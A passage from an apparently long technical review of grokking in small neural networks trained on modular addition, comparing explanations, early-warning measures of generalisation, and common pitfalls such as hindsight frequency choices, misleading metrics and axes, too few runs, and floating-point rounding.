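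The procedure can also miss an algorithm that is there. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, answered 99.6% of unseen sums correctly, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. In these networks, the phase relation often holds only up to half a turn, so the template doesn't fit. A further control, rebuilding networks that had memorised a table of random answers, would test whether memorising alone produces some of the phase relation. Untrained random weights can't show this.

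Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a gentler test in their networks trained modulo 31. At each checkpoint, they kept the neurons fixed and calculated a new last layer from the training sums alone. The refitted network reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the original did. They also measured how much of the variation in the neurons' activity depended only on a + b. While the loss was nearly flat, this share rose from about 2% to 12%. Even an ideal network of squaring neurons reaches only 40%.

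In these runs, part of the delay came from the last layer, which was slow to use features that were already good enough. In Musat's simulation, the last layer was always the best fit to the training sums, but the network still took about 2,000 steps to generalise fully. Either the features or the last layer can therefore cause a delay, and a checkpoint study that measures only one of them may misidentify the cause.

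### The choice of training sums

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) attributes grokking mainly to the data and the design of the network. The paper defines a low-loss region as the set of all weight settings whose loss is below some threshold. The training sums have one such region and the unseen sums have another. In grokking, the weights enter the training region first and reach its overlap with the region for unseen sums much later.

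So far, this is close to a restatement of what grokking is, but it leads to a testable prediction that changing the split between training and test sums can prevent grokking, even if everything else stays the same. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on half the addition table modulo 97, and with a random split it grokked. They then kept all mirror-image sums, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the split, and test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. As they lowered the share of pairs kept together towards 70%, grokking gradually came back.

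Keeping mirror images together also reduces the number of different sums in the training set. If 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one, a random half of the table covers about 3,540 of 4,753 different sums, or 74%, while the special split covers only half. The experiment therefore fits the circuit-efficiency theory too, if repeats of the same sum count only once towards the critical number. Tian and colleagues make a related point when they say that the information in the training set matters, not its size.

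Two comparisons suggest the result is less general than it looks. Musat's data never separated mirror images either, yet his simulated network generalised from 70% of the different sums. In the standard setup, the random 30% split covers only about 51% of the different sums modulo 113, almost the same share as the split that failed, but those networks grokked. The outcome evidently also depends on other choices, such as network design, weight decay and training length.

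Wave structure in a checkpoint doesn't mean that a network is on its way to generalising. In the failed runs, some frequencies still stood out in the weights, though much less clearly than in the networks that grokked. In the networks that Swaroop trained with 30% wrong answers, the most strongly periodic neurons also had well-aligned phases, yet the networks got only 0.4% of unseen sums right.

Tian and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay on a harder task, raising one number to the power of another modulo 1,997. As the range of numbers the network had to learn grew, fewer settings led to pure memorisation and more led to training and test accuracy rising together. They interpret this as the two regions aligning. But the network didn't grok at any setting or range, so the experiment doesn't show grokking disappearing as the regions align.

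### Does grokking need weight decay?

The results are compatible because the experiments differ. Gromov (2023), whose work Swaroop builds on, reported grokking in two-layer networks with no regularisation. The table lists this experiment with the others that did not use weight decay.

| Experiment without weight decay | Task | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | addition modulo 113 | cross-entropy, whole training set in every step, 40,000 epochs | no grokking |
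| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | addition, with 10% of training answers randomised | cross-entropy, two-layer network, 80% of the table in training | fits all the training data, 0% on the test set |
| Power and colleagues | division modulo 97 | small batches, up to a million steps | grokked |
| Thilak and colleagues | division modulo 97 | Adam, with repeated jumps in training loss | grokked |
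| Gromov | addition | squared error, plain gradient descent | grokked |

Networks can grok without weight decay. But the experiments that showed this had something else that may have kept the weights changing after memorisation, such as noise from small batches or the instabilities that Thilak and colleagues describe. Power and colleagues also trained for about 25 times as many steps as Nanda and colleagues, so some of the networks that "never" grokked may have needed more training.

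The loss function also matters. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, a network that has memorised its training sums can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores. Squared error prevents this because it penalises scores that are too large.

A small amount of weight decay can determine whether a network generalises. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, raising the weight decay coefficient λ from 0 to 0.0001 increased test accuracy from 0 to nearly 100%, although the network still memorised the wrong answers in its training set. At 0.0005, it did not retain those answers but still generalised, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

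Tian and colleagues call weight decay a secondary cause because it affects the path the weights take during training but can't produce grokking when the training and test regions already coincide. It could still be decisive in the standard setup, where the regions don't coincide.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network, because they cover different parts of the process. Competition between frequencies explains where the waves come from and predicts that they will be aligned early, as Swaroop found. Circuit efficiency explains why training then favours the waves over memorised answers, and norm minimisation describes the path the weights take. The explanations differ mainly on what drives the change after memorisation, which a few experiments could help to settle.

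One test is to track total weight in networks that differ only in whether their weights start small or large. If norm minimisation is correct, total weight should fall the whole time test accuracy is flat. It did in Nanda and colleagues' network but rose in He and colleagues' network, which also differed in design, training data and weight decay. If starting size alone determines whether total weight rises or falls, norm minimisation describes only networks that begin with more weight than they need.

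Switching off weight decay partway through the flat stretch would be a more direct test. A researcher could resume the standard run from a checkpoint at epoch 5,000, once with decay and once without, keeping the optimiser state both times. If weight decay alone is driving the improvement in restricted loss, that improvement should stop in the run without decay. If restricted loss keeps falling in that run, the training loss must still be contributing, even though its curve looks flat.

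One could test whether the starting weights determine the frequencies by training several networks from the same starting weights on different random splits. If most neurons ended up with the same frequency each time, the frequencies would be largely set before training. If the frequencies changed with the split, then which sums are in the training set would matter more than the equations of He and colleagues allow, since those equations assume training on the whole table.

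Settling the dispute over mirror images would require splits with the same number of different sums but different numbers of mirror pairs. Circuit efficiency, if repeated sums are counted once, predicts that networks trained on these splits will behave much alike. If keeping mirror images together still prevented grokking, the arrangement of the training data would matter independently of the number of different sums.

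## Can earlier checkpoints predict when a network will generalise?

Most explanations of grokking start from a network already known to have grokked, so they can draw on every checkpoint, including the last. A forecast made at epoch 5,000 can use only the checkpoints up to that point. Training accuracy is perfect by then, but test accuracy is close to chance, and the network might generalise in another 5,000 epochs or never. Nanda and colleagues claim to explain the jump in test accuracy, but say they have no general way to predict when it will come.

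Restricted and excluded loss start to change thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps, but computing them requires knowing the final network's key frequencies, or at least that the network computes with waves. For most tasks, nobody knows this much about the algorithm, so several groups have looked for early signs that don't require such knowledge.

### What a forecast has to get right

A forecast might be "once this number passes 20, test accuracy will pass 90% within 2,000 steps". A fair test of it needs:

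- a threshold fixed in advance, because almost any wiggly curve has some level that it happened to cross before the jump;
- new runs that played no part in choosing the measure or the threshold;
- a stated lead time, along with the event it counts towards, since test accuracy can start to rise long before it reaches 90%;
- a count of false alarms that includes runs which never generalise.

False alarms are easy to overlook because most runs in studies of grokking do grok. Suppose that 30 out of 100 runs generalise, and that a test on early checkpoints predicts generalisation in 29 of them and in 35 of the other 70. Only 45% of those predictions are correct, even though the test misses just one run that generalises.

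A useful measure also has to predict generalisation better than trivial rules, such as waiting for training accuracy to reach 100%. In grokking, this always happens before the jump in test accuracy, because memorisation comes before generalisation by definition. But it doesn't indicate when the jump will come, or whether it will come at all.

### Curvature of the loss

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures whether the order of training steps matters. The method takes two random batches of training examples, A and B, and a copy of the current weights. It makes one step on A and then one on B, goes back, and makes the steps in the opposite order. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, both orders would end at the same weights. Xu calls the normalised distance between the two end points the commutator defect:

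D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. Xu takes the median of nine such measurements. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on half the table for each of six operations modulo 97. They grokked four of the operations, including addition, but not the other two. In all 12 runs that grokked (four operations with three seeds each), the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps. The alarm therefore precedes the jump in accuracy, although part of that lead may fall within the jump itself.

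Xu describes D as a measure of curvature, but it can also grow when the gradients shrink. Suppose a network has a single weight x, and the losses on A and B are parabolas with their lowest points at −1 and 1. Working through the formula gives

D = 2 / (|x + 1| × |x − 1|)

The steepness of the parabolas cancels out of D. D is 0.25 at x = 3 and 38 times as large, 9.5, at x = 1.1, even though the curvature is the same everywhere. Curvature does affect D in a real network, but anyone using this measure should plot the size of the gradients next to it.

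False alarms are a bigger problem. On the two operations where networks never generalised, D grew to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold threshold. If all six of those runs also passed the absolute threshold of 20, a third of the 18 alarms were false. D eventually grew at least 513-fold in every run that grokked, so the two groups are easy to separate afterwards, but Xu reports that their early curves overlap. Networks trained without weight decay on the four learnable operations also showed comparable growth but did not generalise.

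The rule also misses some networks that generalise. Xu repeated the experiment at six learning rates, and the same four operations grokked at all of them. With three seeds for each operation and rate, that makes 72 runs, but the lead-time analysis covers only the 43 in which the rule detected an onset. Many of the other 29 probably used high learning rates, where networks grokked in under 1,000 steps and D grew much less.

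### Does the alarm say when?

Xu found that the lead time grows slightly faster than the time to grok, in proportion to the time to grok raised to the power 1.27. At the lowest learning rate, the alarm came after about 5% of the time to grok, which Xu describes as a 95% warning window. But an alarm that came at the same step in every run would produce a similar pattern. If it always came at step 1,000, a run that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17. The formula also can't forecast grokking by itself, because calculating the lead requires knowing the time to grok.

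*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) provides a better test by applying the same thresholds to two new tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. On SCAN, the alarm preceded generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised and never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, the results table lists an early alarm in all 15 runs that generalised, although the text counts 14. Only one run on each task failed to generalise, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

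The dates in the individual runs show that the alarm is of little use for predicting when a network will generalise. They cover three of the learning rates and include every run at those rates that generalised, meaning it reached at least 98% test accuracy in three evaluations in a row.

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm (step) | Generalisation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
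| Dyck | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |

In the first group, the run with the earliest alarm generalised last. In the second, the alarms came at the same step, but one network took more than twice as long as another to generalise. Other learning rates gave more regular results, but someone watching a single run could not know whether it would follow the more regular pattern.

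For modular arithmetic, the step at which one seed groks predicts when another will grok about as well as the alarm does. The three seeds for each operation grokked within 400 to 600 steps of one another, while the alarm's lead times in the same 12 runs varied by 1,000 steps. Xu's paper on modular arithmetic concludes that the defect can reveal changes in the loss landscape, but not whether the network will grok.

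### The path through weight space

Xu also recorded the attention weights during training and found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in their path. Smooth paths tend to have most of their variance in a few directions whatever the network is learning, but these figures were well above those for random walks. The share began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic but kept rising through the transition on SCAN, so a falling share does not precede grokking on every task.

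To test whether these directions matter, Xu found the main ones in a first run, then trained again and, from step 500 onward, weakened the part of the gradient outside 16 of them. Removing three quarters of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Weakening the gradient outside 16 random directions had almost no effect at intermediate strengths, but removing it completely also prevented grokking.

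The complete removal therefore provides little evidence about the chosen directions, since restricting the gradient to any 16 directions is evidently too severe for a network with about 290,000 weights. The partial results look more specific to those directions, but the random control is weak. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening everything outside them shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels this change because it divides each gradient by its recent size. The random control may therefore have barely affected training, in which case comparing against it can't show that the chosen directions are special.

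Xu also tried to bring grokking forward by pushing the weights along the direction in which the two end points differed. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about the usual time, around step 3,200, whether the pushes were in this direction or a random one. So there is no sign that a larger defect causes earlier generalisation in modular arithmetic.

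On the other two tasks, similar pushes sometimes helped. A single large push cut the time to generalise on Dyck from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented generalisation within the time allowed. Repeated small pushes on SCAN brought generalisation forward to step 8,500. Xu calls this 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run, but the ordinary runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so it was about 11% faster than the fastest. Results vary so much between seeds that a few runs are weak evidence for an effect of that size.

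### The local learning coefficient

Another measure of the loss around a checkpoint is the local learning coefficient, λ, which reflects how many directions in weight space leave the loss nearly unchanged. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks.

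Suppose there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂². The set of weights with loss below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can change freely, the set is a strip with width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w₁⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = 1/4. A lower λ means that more directions leave the loss unchanged, or that the loss rises more slowly along them.

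Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with 227,000 weights. Instead, researchers make many small, noisy training steps around the checkpoint, with a pull that keeps the weights close to it, and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of the noisy copies − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples. For the 3,830 sums in the standard setup, n / ln n is about 464, so an average rise of 0.5 would give an estimate of 232. The estimate depends on the size of the noisy steps and the strength of the pull, so both must stay the same for every checkpoint. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is often false in the middle of training. The estimate can then be negative if the noisy steps lead to a lower loss.

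Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob applied this kind of estimate to modular addition networks in 2023. The coefficient should be lower for the wave circuit than for memorisation, since memorising thousands of separate sums probably constrains more of the weights. Even if finished networks differ in this way, the coefficient can predict generalisation only if it falls while test accuracy is still flat, and does so across seeds but not in networks that never generalise. If it falls mainly when the network discards its memorised solution, it will fall during cleanup, at the same time as the test loss, too late to give a warning.

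### Loops in the embedding

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) measured how networks arrange their inputs. They used persistent homology, which finds shapes such as loops in a set of points. They treated each number's row in the embedding as a point and connected all points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increased that distance. A loop appears when connected points form a ring, and disappears once longer connections fill the ring in. Its persistence is the difference between the distances at which it appears and disappears.

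For example, seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are each 0.87 from their neighbours, so a ring forms at that distance. The ring fills in at 1.95, so its persistence is 1.08. Loops that arise by chance in scattered points usually disappear soon after they form.

Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and attention-free networks on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, using 20% to 30% of the addition table as training data and five seeds per setting. In the transformers trained modulo 197, the maximum loop persistence stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. The rise came around step 15,000 to 20,000 with 30% of the table and around step 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%.

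But the changes in shape come too late to predict generalisation. In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching change in shape, while in the attention-free networks the two happened at about the same time. Tang and colleagues saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so the delay is only two checkpoints long, but it appeared in all the transformer runs that grokked. They suggest that a network first learns to give correct answers and then makes its internal arrangement more orderly.

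They also checked whether loops form just because training is long. When they shuffled up to 10% of the training answers, the transformers still grokked and the persistence of the main loop still followed test accuracy. With 20% or more shuffled, the transformers did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the relationship largely disappeared. So the loop is a good sign that this kind of network has generalised.

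This sign doesn't appear on every task, however. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the most persistent loop grew slowly without a sharp change, and no single loop came to dominate. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the circular structure of modular addition, which digit recognition lacks. The method doesn't need a list of key frequencies, but it works best when the solution has the shape it is designed to detect.

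A general search for loops may also miss early structure. In 575-lab's run of the standard network, one frequency formed a clean circle almost 6,000 epochs before test accuracy passed 90%, but the circle was visible only when that frequency was isolated. The full embedding combines several circles with whatever remains of the memorised solution, which makes any single loop harder to detect.

Tang and colleagues also tracked local intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of directions in which a typical point's neighbours spread out. In the transformers, it rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 at grokking. This measure does not require circular structure, but it changes at the same time as test accuracy.

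### How closely sums with the same answer cluster

A network that has learned to add should treat 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 alike. To measure this, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, represent each sum as a point whose coordinates are the network's scores for all the candidate answers. Two points a distance d apart have similarity e^(−td), where t sets the scale. The magnitude potential of a point is a weighted sum of its similarities to a set of points. The weights are chosen to give every point in the set a potential of exactly 1, so a dense cluster doesn't count for much more than a single isolated point.

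The magnitude potential ratio divides a sum's potential from the training sums with the same answer by its potential from all the training sums. For a training sum, the calculation leaves out the sum itself. In an example with t = 1 and two training sums 2 units apart, one with the same answer and one with a different answer, a sum halfway between them has a ratio of 0.57. If it moves to 0.1 units from the one with the same answer, the ratio rises to 0.97.

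In a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 37, the average ratio for the training sums began to rise before accuracy on unseen sums did. The ratio for the unseen sums rose at about the same time as their accuracy. Torkamani and colleagues report a similar pattern in the standard one-layer transformer modulo 113. The training ratio might therefore predict when a network will generalise, and it can be computed without unseen sums.

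But they don't report a lead time in steps or repeats with other seeds, and they didn't test it on modular addition networks that never generalise. They also chose the scale t mainly by trial and error. Their plots use t = 10 for the smaller network and t = 0.01 for the transformer, so there is no obvious value to choose in advance for a new run. The transformer study used 51 checkpoints over 40,000 epochs, an average of one every 800, which is too coarse to detect a short lead.

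The sum of squared weights may predict generalisation as well as the training ratio does. In the network trained modulo 37, the sum began to fall shortly before the ratio rose, and it takes almost no time to compute. Calculating the ratio for the transformer's 51 checkpoints took about 44 minutes for each value of t, while training the network took less than four minutes.

### The spectrum of the weights, and a late collapse

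Some measures use only the weights. Xu looked at the last ten weight updates and measured the gap between their second and third strongest directions. In all 12 runs with weight decay, this gap shrank before grokking, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of 12 matching runs without weight decay, and that run unexpectedly grokked at step 41,700.

This record is better than the commutator defect's, but it is still not a forecast, because Xu calculated the factor from the value at the grokking step, which nobody knows beforehand. The comparison runs had no weight decay, so the measure may partly be detecting weight decay, a setting the researcher already knows. The two operations that failed to generalise despite weight decay would be a stricter test. The gap also depends on the square of the update size, so making the updates about six times smaller would alone shrink it 40-fold.

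Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, used the spectrum to study what they call anti-grokking, in which a network groks but much later its test accuracy collapses while its training accuracy stays perfect. They observed this in a small transformer trained on modular addition for much longer than usual, and in a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps. Unlike in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, the training data stayed the same.

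Their main warning sign is what they call a correlation trap. To look for one, their software shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix W at random. This destroys any pattern in the positions of the weights but keeps their values. It then computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows. These are the squared strengths of the matrix in its main directions, divided by N. For a large random matrix with N rows, M columns and entries of variance σ² around zero, they should not rise much above

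σ² × (1 + √(M/N))²

An eigenvalue far above this limit is a trap. For a matrix with 512 rows and 128 columns, the limit is 2.25σ². If the entries averaged 0.2σ instead of zero, the largest eigenvalue would be more than 5σ², no matter how they were shuffled. Traps therefore show that the values themselves are unusual, for example because their average has shifted or a few weights are huge.

In the MNIST network without weight decay, Prakash and Martin found no traps at the end of memorisation or at peak test accuracy. After test accuracy collapsed, they found 7.5 on average in the first layer and one in the second. With weight decay, they found fewer traps, and test accuracy fell only slightly. In the modular addition network, the number of traps rose as test accuracy dropped. The traps mostly appear at the same time as the collapse, although one plot from just before a collapse already shows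 a single large trap.

Their other measure, calculated before shuffling, is an exponent, α, that describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. In their theory, layers generalise best at α = 2. The average α was close to 2 near peak test accuracy on modular addition, but the estimate is unreliable there because the whole spectrum has an unusual shape. During the collapse, α fell below 2 on MNIST but rose on modular addition, reaching 3.1 in one layer. Checking only for values below 2 would have missed the collapse on modular addition.

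## How can a checkpoint study give the wrong answer?

A researcher can compute every measurement correctly and still draw a false conclusion from the curves. The misleading pattern may come from the choice of frequencies, score, plot or run, or from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Studies of modular addition contain examples of each of these problems, and most are easy to fix.

### Key frequencies chosen in hindsight

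Restricted and excluded loss rely on the key frequencies of the final network, so they can't reveal a circuit that formed and later disappeared. Suppose a network used frequency 20 at epoch 5,000 but stopped using it by the end of training. Restricted loss at epoch 5,000 would filter out frequency 20 and stay high, as if no wave circuit existed yet. Excluded loss would leave frequency 20 in and stay low, so the researcher would attribute the answers to memorisation when they came from waves.

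Networks may drop frequencies during training. For example, one frequency faded from the embedding in 575-lab's run. The sixth frequency in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network may also be left over from an abandoned circuit, but the final weights can't show whether the network ever relied on it.

One variant of excluded loss largely avoids the problem of hindsight. Nanda and colleagues remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the highest loss. While a network only memorises, no single frequency should matter much, so even the highest loss should be close to the ordinary training loss. Once the network depends on any frequency, the highest loss rises, whether or not the final network still uses that frequency. The calculation uses nothing from later checkpoints, so it can be run during training.

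The curves from this variant resembled the original ones, so hindsight probably did not create the main result. A network could still have dropped a frequency during training, though. If it replaced frequency 20 with frequency 14, the maximum could stay high throughout. Plotting all 56 losses separately would show the replacement. The variant still assumes that the circuit uses waves in the usual order of the numbers, so it would probably detect nothing in Nguyen's multiplication networks.

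### Scores that rise because the weights grow

A falling restricted loss can mean that a circuit has grown without becoming any better organised, because doubling every score a network produces changes its loss but not its answers. Suppose the key frequencies alone put the right answer 2 points ahead of each of the 112 wrong ones. The restricted loss is then 2.78. It falls to 1.12 if the lead grows to 4 points and to 0.04 if it grows to 8, although the accuracy is 100% in all three cases. The Gini coefficient doesn't have this problem, because doubling the size of every wave doesn't change it.

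Liu (2026), in *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, tried to define a checkpoint score that measures organisation alone. Two of the scores use α, β and D from He and colleagues' equations, which are the strengths of a neuron's input and output waves at one frequency and their misalignment:

raw score = Σ α² β² cos D, over all neurons and frequencies

normalised score = raw score / Σ α² β²

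Doubling all the weights multiplies the raw score by 16 but does not change the normalised score. Liu computed both scores at 251 checkpoints of a network with 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 23. The network's test accuracy first reached 95% at epoch 10,400.

Neither score tracked the change well. The raw score peaked at epoch 9,400 and then fell while test accuracy was still rising. The normalised score was close to its maximum of 1 long before the network generalised. The table gives each quantity's correlation with test accuracy, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line.

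| Quantity | All 251 checkpoints | Without the first 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.94 | not given |
| Raw score | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Normalised score | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Score from averaged phases | −0.21 | −0.35 |

Weight size had the strongest correlation with test accuracy of the four measures over the whole run, even though it contains no information about phases. When Liu predicted test accuracy from several measures of size, adding the normalised score raised the share of variance explained only from 93.5% to 94.2%. The score's coefficient was slightly negative, so at a given size, better alignment went with slightly lower accuracy. Leaving out 11 early checkpoints more than doubled the normalised score's correlation, so a single correlation over a training run is weak evidence unless the researcher has a reason for choosing that stretch of training.

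The last row of the table comes from averaging each frequency's waves over all the neurons before comparing phases. In a network that adds by majority vote, the phases are spread around the circle, so the waves nearly cancel and the angle of their average is mostly noise. At one checkpoint, the score computed from these averages indicated strong alignment while the individual neurons were poorly aligned.

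The choice of coordinates caused another failure. Liu read the waves from the weights both directly and after converting the weights with the Fourier basis stored in the program. The two versions of the raw score had a correlation of −0.99, so one fell almost exactly as the other rose. A researcher could find out which version is right by building a small set of weights with known phases and checking which one gives the expected score.

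This is a case study of one main run, so it doesn't show that phase alignment is unimportant. It does suggest that new scores should, at minimum, predict something that the size of the weights doesn't.

### How the score and the axis can create a jump

Accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection to emergent abilities, and it applies to checkpoints too. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they blame "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics". Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, which goes from 3% to 33% to 77% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95.

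Others replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Both measures improved only after the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic, still changes abruptly. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' cutoff for emergence, because four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below it despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

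The two sides disagree less than this suggests. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models.

Their objection applies only partly to restricted loss. Restricted loss uses the same formula as test loss, on the same checkpoints, but starts to fall thousands of epochs earlier, so the scoring rule can't explain that difference. The shape of each curve still depends on the rule, though. In the example with 112 wrong answers, raising the lead from 2 points to 4 lowers the loss by 1.67, while raising it from 6 to 8 lowers the loss by only 0.21. Restricted loss can therefore bend even when the circuit is growing steadily. Plotting the strength of each wave in the scores, as Nanda and colleagues do in their appendix, shows the circuit's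 growth more directly.

The choice of time axis also matters. The table shows how much of a plot's width each phase of their main run takes up if the axis ends at epoch 40,000. The logarithmic axis starts at epoch 1.

| Phase | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 3.5% | 68% |
| Circuit formation | 20% | 18% |
| Cleanup | 11.5% | 4% |
| Stable period | 65% | 10% |

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, which looks three times as abrupt on the logarithmic axis as on an ordinary one. The difference is even larger in Power and colleagues' division run, where test accuracy rises from about step 100,000 to nearly a million. That rise looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis from 1 to a million, where it fills about a sixth of the width, but like slow improvement on an ordinary axis, where it fills most of the plot. Both plots are accurate, but only the ordinary one shows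 how many training steps the change took.

### Too few runs

One run can't show whether a result is typical. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often Glimmer-1-Base, a two-layer language model with 11,856 weights and some prior training on web text, generalises over many seeds. Ootani trained it further on arithmetic with moduli of 10 or less and counted a run as a success if its best accuracy on unseen examples reached 70%. Every run started from the same weights, and the seed determined the data split and the order of the examples.

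For addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table in training, the success rate depended heavily on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Success at a 70% threshold | Success at an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives ten seeds per setting, which can't produce 27% or 17%, so that setting must have had more. The stricter threshold is probably the better guide, because a network that had memorised its sums and treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 alike would get about 73% of the unseen sums right without having learned to add.

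The amount of training data also had a threshold, which was higher for larger moduli. On the task ab + cd modulo 7, all three runs failed with 5% of all possible inputs in training, and all three succeeded with 10%. For modulo 10, the threshold was between 20% and 40%, and all five runs with 40% succeeded. Ten earlier runs modulo 10 with about 8% of the inputs had all failed, which had looked like a limit on what such a small network can learn.

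Small samples misled Ootani in the pilot experiments too. On (a + b)(c + d) modulo 10, with 20% of the inputs, none of three runs succeeded, but three of ten did in a larger test. If the true success rate is 30%, three failures in a row happen about a third of the time. Even ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time if the true rate were 26%. A run of successes can mislead in the same way. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main networks grokked, which would happen 5% of the time if the true rate were 55%.

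Rounding can also change the outcome of a run. Ootani trained 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four, which changes only the order in which the processor adds numbers. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, but the totals were similar, at 74 and 81 successes. Moving from a CPU to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 and 85 successes. In early observations, more threads had appeared to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and the graphics processor had appeared to cut it to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions.

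In these small networks, generalisation followed memorisation closely, so the results mainly concern whether a network generalises, rather than a long delay before it does. Either way, the sample size is the number of runs, so 400 checkpoints from one run are a sample of one.

### Rounding that stops training

A flat curve can mean that a network has stopped learning because of rounding. Let m be the right answer's margin, which is its score minus ln(Σ e^score) over all the wrong answers. The network gives the right answer the probability

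p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Once the margin m is so large that adding e^(−m) to 1 still gives 1 after rounding, the right answer's probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient on its score becomes zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the margin at which this happens in three number formats.

| Format | Margin | Probability of the right answer |
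|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 99.999994% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded at every epoch how many training sums had a loss that rounded to zero. Test accuracy stopped improving when this rounding set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit arithmetic than with 64-bit. When 40% of the addition table was used for training, the rounding set in before test accuracy had improved at all, so the run looked like pure memorisation.

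To prevent the rounding, they replaced the exponentials in the probability formula with a function that grows much more slowly, and the networks then grokked even though their weights kept growing. They also deliberately set the right answers' gradients to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. These experiments are strong evidence that rounding caused the failures.

So grokking seemed to need weight decay partly because of errors in computer arithmetic. It is less clear how far these errors explain why Nanda and colleagues' runs without weight decay failed. Barron and colleagues say that Nanda's team used 64-bit numbers to reduce the problem, but in the 2025 experiments 64 bits weren't enough when the training set was small. Repeating the failed runs with a corrected loss would settle the question.

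Rounding can also produce sudden events that look like part of learning. Barron and colleagues attribute the loss spikes that Thilak and colleagues described to the following cycle:

1. The margins pass the limit, and the gradients almost vanish.
2. Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks towards zero.
3. Weight decay or leftover updates bring a few sums back below the limit, and their gradients return.
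4. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny average, takes a huge step, and the loss jumps.

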